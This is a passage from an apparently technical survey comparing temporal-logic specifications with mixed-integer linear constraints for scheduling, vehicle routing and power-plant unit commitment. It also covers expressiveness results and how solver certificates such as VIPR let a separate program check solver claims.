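The two forms have very different relaxations. In the earlier example, three robots cannot each get 4 minutes at a door within the same 10 minutes. The big-M model has three binary variables, one for each pair of robots, and the smallest valid M is 10. Its relaxation allows all three variables to equal 1/2 and every robot to start at minute 0, because the constraints then reduce to 4 ≤ 5. In the time-indexed model, the constraint for minute 3 allows at most one start in minutes 0 to 3, and the constraint for minute 7 allows at most one from minute 4 onwards. The starts can therefore add up to at most two, even if they are fractional, but three robots need three, so the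 relaxation has no solution.

The time-indexed model needs 21 binary variables for this, because each robot has one for each of the 7 possible starting minutes. If the modeler measured time in seconds, the time-indexed model would need 1,083, while the big-M model would still need three.

### Routing

In a **vehicle routing problem**, vehicles leave a depot, visit customers and return at the lowest cost. A binary variable x(i,j) is 1 if a vehicle drives directly from i to j, and T(i) is the time at which it serves i. A big-M constraint connects them:

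T(j) ≥ T(i) + travel(i,j) − M·(1 − x(i,j)).

A timing constraint in vehicle routing requires that a vehicle driving from customer i to customer j serve j no earlier than it can get there. This constraint also rules out a classic error, a loop of customers with no connection to the depot. Each customer in such a loop would have to be served later than the one before, so the first customer's service time would have to be later than itself.

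Once the model includes the visit times, further rules are easy to add. If customer j is at home only from a to b, the constraint is a ≤ T(j) ≤ b. If a parcel must be picked up at p before its delivery at d, the constraints are T(d) ≥ T(p) + travel(p,d) and that the same vehicle visits both. Neither rule adds binary variables, because the x(i,j) already determine the order of the visits.

### Unit commitment

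**Unit commitment** is the problem of deciding which power plants run in each period, at the lowest cost and within their technical limits. Knueven and colleagues describe a typical problem as covering hundreds to thousands of generators over 36 to 48 hours, which grid operators want solved in 10 to 15 minutes. Operators in the United States began switching to mixed-integer programming in 2005, with savings of 5 billion dollars a year by one estimate.

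Garver's three binary variables for each generator and hour are on(t), start(t) and stop(t), and the equation

on(t) − on(t−1) = start(t) − stop(t)

connects them. Most generators have a minimum up-time, which is the number of periods they must run after starting, and a minimum down-time. Lee, Leung and Margot (2004), in *Min-up/min-down polytopes*, give the reasons: frequent switching wears out the generator, puts stress on its operators and increases emissions.

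Ramp limits restrict how fast the output p(t) can change. If a running plant can add 50 megawatts per hour, and a plant that has just started can produce at most 100, the constraint is

p(t) − p(t−1) ≤ 50·on(t−1) + 100·start(t).

Start-up costs depend on how long the plant has been off, because a boiler cools down. Suppose a plant has to stay off for at least 4 hours, and a start costs 1,000 dollars after up to 7 hours and 3,000 after a longer break. The model splits each start into two types, with start(t) = hot(t) + cold(t), and allows a hot start only after a recent stop:

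hot(t) ≤ stop(t−4) + stop(t−5) + stop(t−6) + stop(t−7).

Cold starts need no such constraint, because a solver that minimises cost will choose the hot start whenever it can.

### The same rules as formulas

The table gives a temporal-logic formula for each rule. An operator without brackets runs to the end of the plan, and "done" stays true once a job has ended. L is the number of periods a unit must stay on, and K is the number it must stay off.

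| Rule | Formula | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| B starts after A ends | G(start B → done A) | s(B) ≥ s(A) + 2 |
| A and B never overlap | G ¬(A runs ∧ B runs) | two big-M inequalities, or one sum per period |
| A starts at hour r or later | G[0,r−1] ¬(start A) | s(A) ≥ r |
| B ends by hour d | F[0,d] done B | s(B) + 3 ≤ d |
| A single visit takes place between a and b | F[a,b] visit | a ≤ T(j) ≤ b |
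| Pickup before delivery | ¬deliver U pickup | T(d) ≥ T(p) + travel(p,d) |
| Minimum up-time | G(start → G[0,L−1] on) | start(t−L+1) + … + start(t) ≤ on(t) |
| Minimum down-time | G(stop → G[0,K−1] ¬on) | stop(t−K+1) + … + stop(t) ≤ 1 − on(t) |
| Output of a running plant rises by at most R | G(on before → p − previous p ≤ R) | p(t) − p(t−1) ≤ R·on(t−1) + a start-up term |
| A start after at least 8 hours off | G[0,7] ¬on ∧ F[8,8] on | cold(t), with its price in the objective |

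STL predicates refer to the state at one time step, so a formula can express a ramp limit only if the state includes the previous output and on-off status. The last formula identifies a cold start but does not forbid it. The cost of that start belongs in the objective, whether or not the modeler uses logic.

### Two ways to write a minimum up-time

The obvious way to state a minimum up-time of L periods is pairwise:

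on(t) − on(t−1) ≤ on(s) for s = t, …, t+L−1.

The left side is 1 only if the unit starts at t, and the unit must then be on in each of the L periods. Rajan and Takriti (2005), in *Minimum Up/Down Polytopes of the Unit Commitment Problem with Start-Up Costs*, replace these inequalities with a single one per period, the **turn-on inequality**:

start(t−L+1) + … + start(t) ≤ on(t).

If the unit is off at t, it cannot have started in the last L periods. If it is on, it can have started at most once in that time. (Rajan and Takriti print the pairwise range one period too long. Lee and colleagues have it right.)

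Both versions allow the same on/off schedules, but their relaxations differ. For example, with L = 3, the fractional schedule 0, ½, 1, ½ has a half-start in period 2 and another in period 3. The pairwise form constrains each half-start separately, so it requires on(4) ≥ ½, which holds. The turn-on inequality adds the two half-starts and requires on(4) ≥ 1, so it excludes the schedule.

Rejecting this schedule is correct because it is not an average of real schedules. Every schedule in such an average would be off in period 1 and on in period 3, so it would have started in period 2 or 3 and would still be on in period 4. The average for period 4 would therefore be 1.

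Rajan and Takriti prove that this argument always works for a single unit. The turn-on inequalities, the corresponding ones for minimum down-times, start(t) ≥ 0 and start(t) ≥ on(t) − on(t−1) together describe the convex hull of the schedules the unit can follow. Malkin and Wolsey proved the same result independently. The proof extends a schedule one period at a time. Suppose the first T − 1 periods of a fractional schedule are a weighted average of schedules the unit can follow. In period T, some of these have to start and others have to stop. The minimum down-time inequality guarantees that enough of the weight lies on schedules that have been off long enough to start, and the turn-on inequality guarantees that enough lies on schedules that have been on long enough to stop.

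The number of inequalities grows linearly with the number of periods. If electricity prices are fixed and a unit's costs depend only on when it runs and starts, an ordinary linear program finds the unit's best schedule without branching.

A year earlier, Lee and colleagues had described the hull using only the on(t) variables. One of their inequalities for L = 3 is

on(3) ≤ on(1) + on(4).

A unit that is on in period 3 but off in periods 1 and 4 would run for at most 2 periods, which is too short. The schedule 0, ½, 1, ½ also violates this inequality. But without start variables, the description needs 2^(L − 1) inequalities for every starting period that is not near the end of the plan. For a minimum up-time of 24 hours, that is about 8.4 million inequalities per starting period. Lee and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the inequality a fractional schedule violates most, so a solver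 can add inequalities only as needed. Rajan and Takriti show that eliminating the start variables from their description produces exactly these inequalities. Additional variables make a tight formulation much easier to write down, as in Kurtz and Lin's grid encoding.

### Measured effects

Rajan and Takriti compared the two forms on a real problem with 32 generators and 72 periods, and on smaller versions of it. They ran CPLEX 9.0 on a laptop, with a five-hour time limit. The table shows five of their nine problems.

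| Generators | Periods | Seconds, pairwise | Seconds, turn-on | Branches, pairwise | Branches, turn-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 332 | 39 | 291 | 216 |
| 26 | 54 | 2,962 | 108 | 970 | 102 |
| 20 | 72 | 1,367 | 209 | 72 | 274 |
| 26 | 72 | 7,249 | 305 | 1,061 | 395 |
| 32 | 72 | over 18,000 | 658 | 1,696 | 711 |

CPLEX ran 6.5 to 27 times as fast with the turn-on inequalities on the eight problems it solved with both forms. Better bounds explain only part of the speedup. With 20 generators and 72 periods, the search using the turn-on inequalities had almost four times as many branches but took less than a sixth of the time, because a program with one inequality per period is much smaller than one with an inequality for every pair. Adding Lee and colleagues' inequalities during the search was slightly faster than the turn-on form on some problems, but took 1,675 seconds on the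 largest.

All nine problems come from one data set, and solvers have changed a lot since 2005. The turn-on inequality has nevertheless become standard. Knueven and colleagues compared 41 formulations on 68 realistic problems, using Gurobi 8.0.1. All six formulations in their main comparison contain the turn-on inequality or an equivalent, so the differences between them come from other rules, such as ramp limits and start-up costs. The table gives average solve times in seconds for four of the six, counting a run that timed out as 300 seconds, or 600 for the largest problems.

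| Test problems | 2013 formulation by Morales-España and colleagues | Tight | Compact | Best random combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 generators | 86 | 51 | 43 | 32 |
| 410 generators, California | 117 | 57 | 101 | 147 |
| About 900 generators | 341 | 269 | 310 | 309 |

Knueven and colleagues found the random combination by testing 1,000 mixtures of published constraints on the problems with 73 generators, so its success there is unsurprising. The tight formulation was the fastest on the larger problems, though simpler ramp limits reduced its average time on the largest ones from 269 to 243 seconds, and a looser description of production costs reduced it to 230.

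A complete description of the hull for one generator with ramp limits is also known, but its size grows with the cube of the number of periods, and Knueven and colleagues consider it too large for practical use. Even a perfect description of every generator would leave some branching, because the generators have to meet demand together and the relaxation can switch on half a unit, as in the example with three heaters. Bendotti, Fouilhoux and Rottner (2016) study additional inequalities for several units that share a demand in *The Min-up/Min-down Unit Commitment polytope*.

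### What a formula compiler produces

The standard translation of the minimum up-time formula gives the pairwise form. At step t, the formula unrolls to "on at t−1, or off at t, or on throughout t to t+L−1". If z(t) stands for the last alternative, the constraints are

- on(t−1) + (1 − on(t)) + z(t) ≥ 1
- z(t) ≤ on(s) for s = t, …, t+L−1

The upper line requires z(t) to be at least on(t) − on(t−1). Combining it with the lower line gives the pairwise inequalities, so the relaxation allows the schedule 0, ½, 1, ½. The turn-on inequality relies on a unit not being able to start twice within L periods. This follows from the rule as a whole, but a compiler that translates one operator at a time does not use it.

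Other wordings of the minimum up-time rule can give a looser linear relaxation. For L = 3, the rule is equivalent to forbidding the patterns off-on-off and off-on-on-off, but the relaxation of this form also allows the fractional schedule 0, ½, ½, 0, which the pairwise form excludes.

A compiler could avoid these problems by recognising common patterns and inserting the best known constraints for them. This is technically feasible for a pattern as simple as G(start → G[0,L−1] on). Wolff and colleagues already take this approach with separate encodings for "again and again" and "eventually always". The standard translation of Raman and colleagues has no such step for minimum up-times, though other tools may have one.

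Solvers also repair weak formulations to some extent. For L = 3, adding the pairwise inequalities on(2) − on(1) ≤ on(4) and on(3) − on(2) ≤ on(4) to the obvious on(3) − on(1) ≤ 1 gives

2·(on(3) − on(1) − on(4)) ≤ 1.

The expression in brackets must be a whole number, so it is at most 0, which gives Lee and colleagues' inequality. Solvers look for such cuts automatically, but Rajan and Takriti left CPLEX's automatic cuts on in all their tests and the pairwise form was still much slower.

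Patterns would be harder to recognise when rules interact. Minimum up-times, ramp limits and start-up costs all restrict the same variables, and researchers have needed separate proofs to find tight constraints for various combinations of these rules. Knueven and colleagues conclude that the fastest combination has to be found by experiment. A compiler would need a library of such results and a way to choose between them. For a standard problem, it is easier to start from the specialised model and compile only the unusual rules.

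### Temporal logic on top of a routing model

Karaman and Frazzoli (2008), in *Vehicle Routing Problem with Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, added temporal logic to a routing model for teams of drones. They kept the usual routing constraints except the requirement that every target be visited. Instead, a formula in metric temporal logic specifies which visits are necessary. Their earlier *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic* used a version of LTL, so it could not set time limits.

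Each basic statement, such as "drone 2 has served target 4", gets a binary variable for whether it ever becomes true and a continuous variable τ for when. Both come from the routing model. The binary variable is the sum of the variables for the drone's possible trips to the target, and τ is the service time T. Temporal operators become limits on τ. "Eventually within 90 minutes" means the statement becomes true and τ ≤ 90, and "not during the first 24 minutes" means τ ≥ 24. "And", "or" and "not" use the same constraints as the standard STL translation.

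In their example, three drones can complete either of two missions:

- They serve targets 1, 4 and 5 within 90 minutes. Only drone 2 may serve target 4, and not before minute 24. Drone 1 has to land at a certain site, but only after that visit.
- They serve targets 2 and 3 within 42 minutes, with target 3 first and target 2 not before minute 36.

In the optimal plan, drone 2 completes the first mission and serves target 4 at minute 26. Drone 1 waits at the launch site for 3 minutes so that it lands at the same moment. When Karaman and Frazzoli moved the earliest time for target 4 from minute 24 to minute 30, the optimal plan switched to the second mission. If the objective weights every drone's flying time equally, this is because the landing times add up to 78 minutes in the first plan and about 82 in the second. Serving target 4 at minute 30 instead of 26 would have delayed both landings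 in the first plan by 4 minutes, raising its total to 86.

The logic made it easy to state a choice between missions with different targets, deadlines and drones. A modeler could have added the same choice by hand with a few more binary variables, but would have had to work out new constraints for each mission. Every temporal operator became a limit on service times already in the routing model, so the logic added no new kind of timing constraint. The number of variables still did not depend on the length of the mission, which is the routing model's main advantage. Unrolling the example's six basic statements minute by minute over 90 minutes would take 546 truth values. Karaman and Frazzoli report no solve times, so the example does not show how many targets the method can handle. More recent work, such as *Optimal On the fly Route Planning with Rich Transportation Requests* (2025), also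 uses temporal logic for transport requests that go beyond trips from A to B.

The method allows at most one visit to each target, which rules out patrols. It also does not allow nested temporal operators, so all time limits count from the start of the mission. Karaman and Frazzoli motivate their work with a customer who wants a package delivered within a fixed time after its pickup. That rule requires nesting, as in G(pickup → F[0,30] deliver), so their algorithm does not cover it. An ordinary routing model needs only one linear inequality to express it, T(d) − T(p) ≤ 30.

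## Can temporal logic express anything that linear and integer constraints cannot?

The scheduling and power-plant rules above can each be written as both a formula and a set of constraints, but these examples don't show that every rule can. A formula and a set of constraints express the same rule if exactly the same trajectories satisfy both. By this standard, temporal logic can express more than linear inequalities can, but no more than mixed-integer linear constraints under certain conditions. This second result depends on the horizon being finite, the predicates being linear and every variable having a lower and an upper limit.

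### Linear inequalities alone

Linear inequalities cannot express the tank's "eventually" rule, because a trajectory halfway between two acceptable ones can break it. For example, the trajectories (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy "x ≥ 1 at step 0 or step 1", but their midpoint (½, ½) does not.

Extra continuous variables do not help. If linear constraints with an extra variable y allow (1, 0) when y = a and (0, 1) when y = b, they also allow (½, ½) when y = (a + b)/2. More generally, Basu, Martin and colleagues (2017) recall in *Mixed-integer linear representability, disjunctions, and Chvátal functions* that any set described by linear inequalities with extra continuous variables can also be described by linear inequalities without them. Fourier–Motzkin elimination finds this description by combining inequalities until the extra variables cancel. For example, x ≤ y and y ≤ 3 become x ≤ 3.

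Rounding does help. If levels cannot be negative, the rule is equivalent to requiring that the two levels, each rounded down to a whole metre, add up to at least 1. Basu and colleagues prove that systems of inequalities built from weighted sums and rounding describe exactly the sets that mixed-integer linear constraints describe.

Some uses of "or" need neither rounding nor integers, though. If the pump can only add water, the level never falls, so "at least 2 metres at some step from 0 to 3" is equivalent to x(3) ≥ 2, and the set of acceptable trajectories is convex.

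### Finite unions of polyhedra

A **polyhedron** is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. Apart from strict inequalities, every STL rule with linear predicates and upper time limits describes a finite union of polyhedra. The proof is by induction on the structure of the rule. Once every "not" has been pushed inwards, a predicate at a given step is a single linear inequality. "Or" and "eventually" take the union of finite unions, which is also a finite union. "And" and "always" intersect finite unions, which gives another finite union. For example, "(A or B) and (C or D)" is the union of "A and C", "A and D", "B and C" and "B and D". Over a finite horizon, "until" is an "or" of several "ands".

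Bahari Kordabad and colleagues call the polyhedra implicants and also prove a numerical version of this result. If an implicant's score is the lowest value among its predicates, the robustness of the whole rule equals the highest score of any implicant.

Robert Jeroslow and James Lowe worked out which of these unions a MILP can represent. A MILP with binary variables can represent a set exactly when the set is a finite union of polyhedra with the same **recession cone**, which is the set of directions in which one can move forever without leaving the polyhedron. Vielma (2012) gives a short proof of this binary case in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming Formulation Techniques*.

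- From program to union: fixing the binary variables at one combination of 0s and 1s leaves a linear program, whose feasible points form a polyhedron. Another combination changes only the constants in the inequalities. The recession cone depends only on the coefficients of the continuous variables, so it stays the same.
- From union to program: in Balas's formulation with binary weights, every copy of the variables except the selected one has its constants multiplied by 0, so its values can only form a direction in the recession cone. Adding this direction to the selected point does not leave the selected polyhedron, because all the polyhedra have the same cone.

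The only direction of this kind in a bounded polyhedron is the zero vector. So if every variable has a lower and an upper limit, the condition always holds, and every finite union of polyhedra can be encoded as a MILP. Linear dynamics only add linear equations to the description of each polyhedron, so the result also covers the whole planning problem.

### Unbounded values, strict inequalities and curves

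Without limits on the variables, even "eventually" can be impossible to encode. Suppose x(0) and x(1) can be any real numbers, and the rule is "x(0) ≥ 2 or x(1) ≥ 2". The trajectories (2, −1), (2, −2), (2, −3) and so on all satisfy the rule. A program's binary variables have only finitely many combinations of values, so one combination must admit infinitely many of these trajectories. Its recession cone then contains the direction (0, −1), and so do the cones of all other combinations. For the same reason, the trajectories (−1, 2), (−2, 2), (−3, 2) and so on put the direction (−1, 0) into every cone. The program must also admit (2, 2), which satisfies the rule. Moving 2 units from there in each of these directions leads to (0, 0), so the program would admit that trajectory too, although it violates the rule.

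No M is large enough for the big-M constraint here, and the proof shows that no other encoding works either, even with unbounded integer variables. *Mixed-integer bilevel representability* (Basu, Ryan and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) uses a similar argument for another set. Forbidding negative levels solves the problem, even if the tank has no rim. Both polyhedra then contain exactly the directions in which no level falls, and M = 2 works.

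Vielma mentions another set that no MILP can represent, in which one number equals the maximum of several others that are at least 0 but have no upper limit. Computing the robustness of an "eventually" requires taking such a maximum, so the robustness encoding also depends on these numbers being bounded. Curved convex constraints relax the condition on recession cones. For example, *Shapes and recession cones in mixed-integer convex representability* (2021) constructs a set from infinitely many convex pieces that have infinitely many different recession cones.

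Strict inequalities cause a smaller problem. Vielma notes that every set that a MILP can represent is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points. The rule x < 2 allows 1.9, 1.99, 1.999, ... but not their limit, 2. A modeler can replace "<" with "≤", which usually adds only harmless boundary points. In rare cases, this makes an impossible rule satisfiable, as when "above 2 and below 2" becomes "exactly 2". The modeler can instead use a small margin, like the ε in the standard translation.

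Some curved predicates, such as "the robot is at least 5 metres from the person", cannot be expressed by any MILP. Every point on the circle of radius 5 metres around the person satisfies this rule, but the midpoint between any two of them is too close. Binary variables have only finitely many combinations of values, so at least one combination would have to admit two points on the circle, and therefore their midpoint. *Mixed-integer convex representability* (2017) uses a general form of this argument that covers any number of integer variables and also programs with curved convex constraints. "Within 5 metres of the charger" is convex, so solvers that accept curved convex constraints can handle it exactly.

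Linear and integer constraints can thus only approximate an STL formula that contains the distance rule. This limitation comes from the rule rather than the temporal operators, since it already arises at a single step.

### Budgets and counts

Linear constraints can also express limits that standard STL formulas over the same variables cannot. Suppose a pump adds nonnegative amounts u(0) and u(1) in two steps, and the total may be at most 1 metre. This budget is one linear inequality, u(0) + u(1) ≤ 1, but no standard STL formula over the pumped amounts can express it.

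Each STL predicate refers to a single step, so an implicant restricts u(0) and u(1) separately and describes a rectangle. A formula therefore describes a finite union of rectangles, while the budget describes a triangle. Infinitely many points lie on the triangle's slanted side, where the amounts add to 1. If finitely many rectangles cover these points, some rectangle contains at least two of them, such as (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). That rectangle also contains (0.6, 0.7), which exceeds the budget by 0.3 metres.

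The usual remedy is to add a running total to the state, with s(0) = 0 and s(t+1) = s(t) + u(t). The budget then becomes the predicate s ≤ 1 at step 2. The water level in the earlier examples was already a running total, but only of net pumping, since water pumped out cancels water pumped in.

The same method works for any linear inequality over a whole trajectory. It needs one extra state to accumulate the weighted sum, and no binary variables. With such states, STL can express every MILP whose variables are bounded, because the feasible trajectories form a finite union of polyhedra, though the formula may have to list a huge number of them. Another remedy is to extend the language with a sum operator, which a compiler can translate directly into a linear inequality.

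A limit on the number of starts is different because a start variable can only be 0 or 1. "At most 3 starts in a 24-hour plan" is the inequality start(0) + … + start(23) ≤ 3. STL can express this without an extra state by forbidding a start that is followed by a second, a third and a fourth, which takes four nested "eventually" operators. Limiting the starts in every 24-hour period of a longer plan is harder. Each nested operator measures time from the previous start, so the formula must ensure that the three gaps together fit into one period. One way is to list all 1,771 ways of placing three more starts in the 23 hours after the first. The linear version needs only one short inequality per period.

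Unbounded integer variables can express sets that no bounded STL formula with linear predicates can. Vielma gives the example x = 2y₁ + 3y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are nonnegative integers, so x can be any nonnegative integer except 1. A bounded STL formula can only describe a finite union of polyhedra, and one of those polyhedra would have to contain infinitely many of these integers, and therefore also the fractions between them, which are not in the set.

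### Rules that one finite program cannot express in full

Some temporal rules cover an unbounded horizon or more than one trajectory. Most of them have a restricted form that can be encoded in a MILP. As a baseline for comparing sizes, the earlier rule that the tank must reach 2 metres within 5 steps of every step from 0 to 20 needs 26 binary variables.

A mixed-integer program has finitely many variables, so it cannot represent every infinite trajectory. It can represent lassos, trajectories that follow a finite path and then repeat a loop forever. Encoding lassos of a chosen length k adds k binary variables for the loop and a number of truth variables proportional to k.

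If a rule has to hold regardless of the weather or what other people do, the planner needs one plan that works for infinitely many possible disturbances. This is easy if the rule consists only of linear predicates, "and" and "always", and the disturbances add to the state. For example, if a leak can lower the tank's level by up to 0.1 metres per step, the planned level without leaks must be at least 0.1·t metres at step t to keep the tank from running dry. The program stays the same size because only its constants change.

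An "or" in the specification makes this harder. Suppose wind can push a robot at position 0 up to 1 metre left or right, and a rock occupies everything strictly between −1 and 1. Staying put avoids the rock if the wind pushes the robot a full metre either way, but fails if there is no wind, so checking only the extremes is not enough. If the wind always pushed the robot exactly 1 metre, staying put would be a valid plan, even though the robot could not know in advance which side of the rock it would end up on. A program that fixes the side in advance needs no extra binary variables, but it excludes this plan.

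To find it, the program needs separate states and binary variables for each possible disturbance. With 1,000 possible disturbances, the tank rule needs 26,000 binary variables. Two possible disturbances at each of 25 steps already produce about 34 million sequences.

A controller that reacts makes the problem harder still, because there must be a first input such that, for every disturbance, there is a second input, and so on. Basu and colleagues study a simpler case with two levels, in which a leader makes a decision and a follower then optimises its own objective. The leader can represent the planner, and the follower the worst disturbance. If only the leader has integer variables, deciding whether a solution exists is in NP, as it is for ordinary MILPs. If the follower has them too, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Finding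 the worst disturbance for an STL rule generally requires integer variables, because it means satisfying the rule's negation.

The follower's integer variables nevertheless add almost no expressive power. Basu and colleagues prove that, apart from boundary points, both kinds of two-level program describe finite unions of sets that MILPs can represent. If the variables are bounded, an equivalent MILP therefore exists, but no efficient method can produce it in general unless the two complexity classes are equal.

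**Probabilities.** Tumova and colleagues mention several logics for uncertain systems, including a probabilistic version of STL and one that limits the risk of violating individual predicates. Limits on individual predicates are the easiest to encode. Suppose the error in the water level follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. For the actual level to be at least 0 with a probability of 95 percent, the planned level must be at least 0.16 metres, so again only a constant changes.

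If an "always" over 26 steps must hold with at least 95 percent probability, the planner can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of failure equally among the steps. The required level rises to 0.29 metres, and the program remains linear. This is safe but cautious, because it double-counts a run that fails at two steps. The planner can instead draw 1,000 random disturbances, add a binary variable for each to record whether the rule fails, and allow at most 50 failures. Vielma describes similar variables for tracking violated constraints. The tank rule would then need 27,000 binary variables, and the plan would meet the 95 percent requirement for the sample but only approximately for the true distribution.

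Tumova and colleagues also describe branching-time logics, whose formulas apply to a tree of possible futures instead of a single sequence. In a probabilistic version of these logics, a formula can set a limit on the probability of reaching a state. If the model has finitely many states, a linear program with one variable per state can calculate the highest probability any controller can achieve.

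A **hyperproperty** is a rule about a set of trajectories, such as "all runs end at the same water level". Ordinary temporal logic cannot express this rule because it evaluates a formula on each trajectory separately. A tank that always ends at 1 metre satisfies the rule, and so does one that always ends at 2 metres. A formula for the rule would have to accept the trajectories of both tanks. It would then also accept a third tank that can end at either level, which breaks the rule.

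A solver can search for a fixed number of trajectories at once if the MILP includes a copy of the variables for each. For example, it can look for two runs that start at the same level and end at different ones. If each run must also obey the tank rule, this takes 52 binary variables, plus one to choose which run ends higher. To show that no such pair exists, the solver must prove the program infeasible. Rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that …" are as difficult as planning against disturbances.

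**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual rule compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, as in "the tank is never emptier than it would have been with the pump off". A MILP can express this by adding a second copy of the tank level, with the same rain but no pumping, and requiring the real level to never fall below the copy. This needs no binary variables. The modeler must decide what stays the same in both cases (here, the rain).

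Comparing a plan with the best action available at the time is harder, because the program must contain another optimisation problem. If this inner problem is a linear program, its optimality conditions require that each inequality either holds with equality or has a number called its multiplier equal to 0. Encoding this choice takes one multiplier and one binary variable per inequality, and big-M constraints need bounds on the multipliers. Basu and colleagues prove that two-level programs without integer variables describe exactly the finite unions of polyhedra. If the inner problem has integer variables, the difficulty rises as it does for disturbances.

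### Shorter descriptions of the same rule

Two languages with equal expressive power can differ greatly in **succinctness**, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Consider a tank whose level must never be strictly between 1 and 2 metres:

G[0,39] (x ≤ 1 ∨ x ≥ 2).

Listing the polyhedra instead would require at least 2⁴⁰ of them. There are 2⁴⁰ trajectories in which the level at each of the 40 steps is exactly 1 or 2, and all of them obey the rule. Any two of them differ at some step, where their midpoint has a level of 1.5 and breaks the rule, so no polyhedron in the list can contain both.

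| Description | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| STL formula | one line | the same line with a different time limit |
| MILP | 40 binary variables | 80 binary variables |
| List of polyhedra | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

All three descriptions express the same rule. The argument also shows that any MILP for this rule needs at least 40 binary variables, because each combination of their values describes a convex set and the program needs at least 2⁴⁰ combinations. Integer variables with a wider range would not reduce this number. With only 39, at least two of the 2⁴⁰ trajectories would have the same variables odd and the same variables even. Averaging each variable's two values would then give a whole number, so the program would also admit the midpoint of the two trajectories.

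The formula is shorter than the MILP because the number of steps is written in digits in the formula, while the MILP has separate variables for each step. Adding a zero to a time limit can make the MILP ten times as large. The solver must still solve the larger MILP, so the shorter formula does not make planning faster.

Other rules are shorter to write as constraints. The rule "the number of starts in 24 hours is even" takes one equation, start(0) + … + start(23) = 2y, where y is a whole number. Listing the rule's implicants takes about 8.4 million entries. An STL formula can be much shorter than that list, but it is simple only if the state records whether the number of starts so far is even.

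Apart from what it can express, temporal logic can be easier to reuse and read. An engineer can use the same formula to check recorded data, test a simulation or generate constraints for different solvers, whereas constraints written for one model contain its time steps and values of M. People who know the notation may also find nested deadlines easier to read as a formula, but a budget is clearer as a sum. Many users need help writing formulas. Tumova and colleagues describe tools that accept structured English or drawings, learn formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour, or use language models to translate ordinary language. Similar tools could generate mixed-integer constraints directly, so how easy it is to write formulas or constraints depends partly on the software available for each.

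## What does a solver's answer prove about safety?

A solver can return a plan, claim that the plan is optimal, or claim that no plan exists. Anyone can check a plan without trusting the solver, by running the planned inputs through the dynamics and computing the rule's robustness on the resulting trajectory. This check takes far less time than finding the plan, and because it uses the formula instead of the constraints, it catches some translation mistakes, such as an "until" whose constraints do not match its definition.

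The other two claims are about all the plans the solver did not return. In the heater example, the claim that no combination costs less than 7 relied on a bound for a branch whose four combinations the solver never examined. If that bound had been wrong, checking the returned plan would not have revealed the error. A false claim of optimality usually only costs money, but a false claim that no plan exists can be dangerous, because engineers also use solvers to look for a trajectory that breaks a safety rule and take the answer "none exists" as proof that the system is safe.

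Such errors are rare but do occur. Hoen and Gleixner checked SCIP's branch-and-bound decisions afterwards in exact arithmetic and found that all of them were correct in the overwhelming majority of cases. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that Gurobi falsely claimed optimality nine times, on four problems, and that a version of SCIP that uses exact arithmetic gave four wrong results. Rounding should not affect an exact solver, so programming errors probably caused the four wrong SCIP results.

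### A proof that a simple program can check

A **certificate** is data that a solver outputs with its answer so that a separate, simple program can check the answer. For a linear program, a list of multipliers, one for each constraint, is enough. The checker scales each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results to get the claimed bound. A mixed-integer program may have no such short proof, so its certificate can be as long as the search.

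Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, proposed a file format called VIPR for these longer proofs. The file contains the original constraints, the best solution, the claim, and a list of further inequalities. Each inequality in the list needs one of four justifications:

- It is a sum of earlier inequalities, each times a suitable number.
- It rounds an earlier inequality. If a and b are whole numbers and a + b ≥ 6.5, then a + b ≥ 7.
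- It is an assumption, such as "heater C is off".
- It follows from both halves of a case distinction, such as "C is off" and "C is on", so it holds without either assumption.

For the heaters, let a, b and c be 1 if the heater is on. The cost is 4a + 3b + 7c, and the following lines prove that it is at least 7:

| Line | Inequality | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a + 3b + 4c ≥ 5 | given (heat demand) |
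| 2 | a ≥ 0 | given |
| 3 | b ≤ 1 | given |
| 4 | c ≤ 0 | assumption |
| 5 | 4a + 3b + 7c ≥ 7 | 2 × line 1 − 3 × line 3 − line 4 |
| 6 | c ≥ 1 | assumption |
| 7 | 4a + 3b + 7c ≥ 8 | line 1 + 2 × line 2 + 3 × line 6 |
| 8 | 4a + 3b + 7c ≥ 7 | lines 5 and 7 cover both cases |

The checker reads the list from top to bottom and recalculates every sum with exact fractions. It also tracks the assumptions each line depends on. Line 5 holds only if c ≤ 0, but line 8 no longer depends on an assumption, because c is a whole number and must be either at most 0 or at least 1. The checker then confirms that the plan with A and B on meets the demand and costs 7.

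Rounding can shorten the proof here. The first relaxation already showed that the cost is at least 6.5, and the cost is always a whole number, so it is at least 7.

The list proves that no plan exists only if it ends in a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Suppose the tank starts empty and must hold at least 2 metres at step 1. The constraints are x(0) = 0, x(1) = x(0) + u(0), u(0) ≤ 1 and x(1) ≥ 2. Adding them with the right signs cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≥ 1.

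The checker does not depend on how the solver chose its branches or found its cuts. This matters because, as Cheung and colleagues point out, modern solvers easily have several hundred thousand lines of code, and formally verifying all of it would be very ambitious. A checker for four rules is small enough that other people can write their own. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists one for this format, cake_vipr, which has a formal proof that its code is correct. Szeider (2026) mentions in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* that a project translating the rules into SMT formulas uncovered ambiguities in the format's specification.

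A certificate covers only the program written in its file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that implementation errors may make this a different program from the one the user had in mind. For example, if an STL compiler drops the tank's upper limit, the solver can produce a valid certificate for a program that allows overflows. *RPX* (2026) addresses part of this problem with certificates that relate one mixed-integer program to a reformulation of it. A separate check is still needed to show that the original program matches what the user wrote in ordinary language.

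### What certificates cost

Cheung and colleagues added certificates to an exact version of SCIP and tested it on 107 problems, with a limit of one hour and 10 gigabytes per certificate. The table gives averages for the problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates.

| | 39 easier problems | 13 numerically difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solving without a certificate | 23.2 s | 22.9 s |
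| Solving with a certificate | 48.0 s | 40.7 s |
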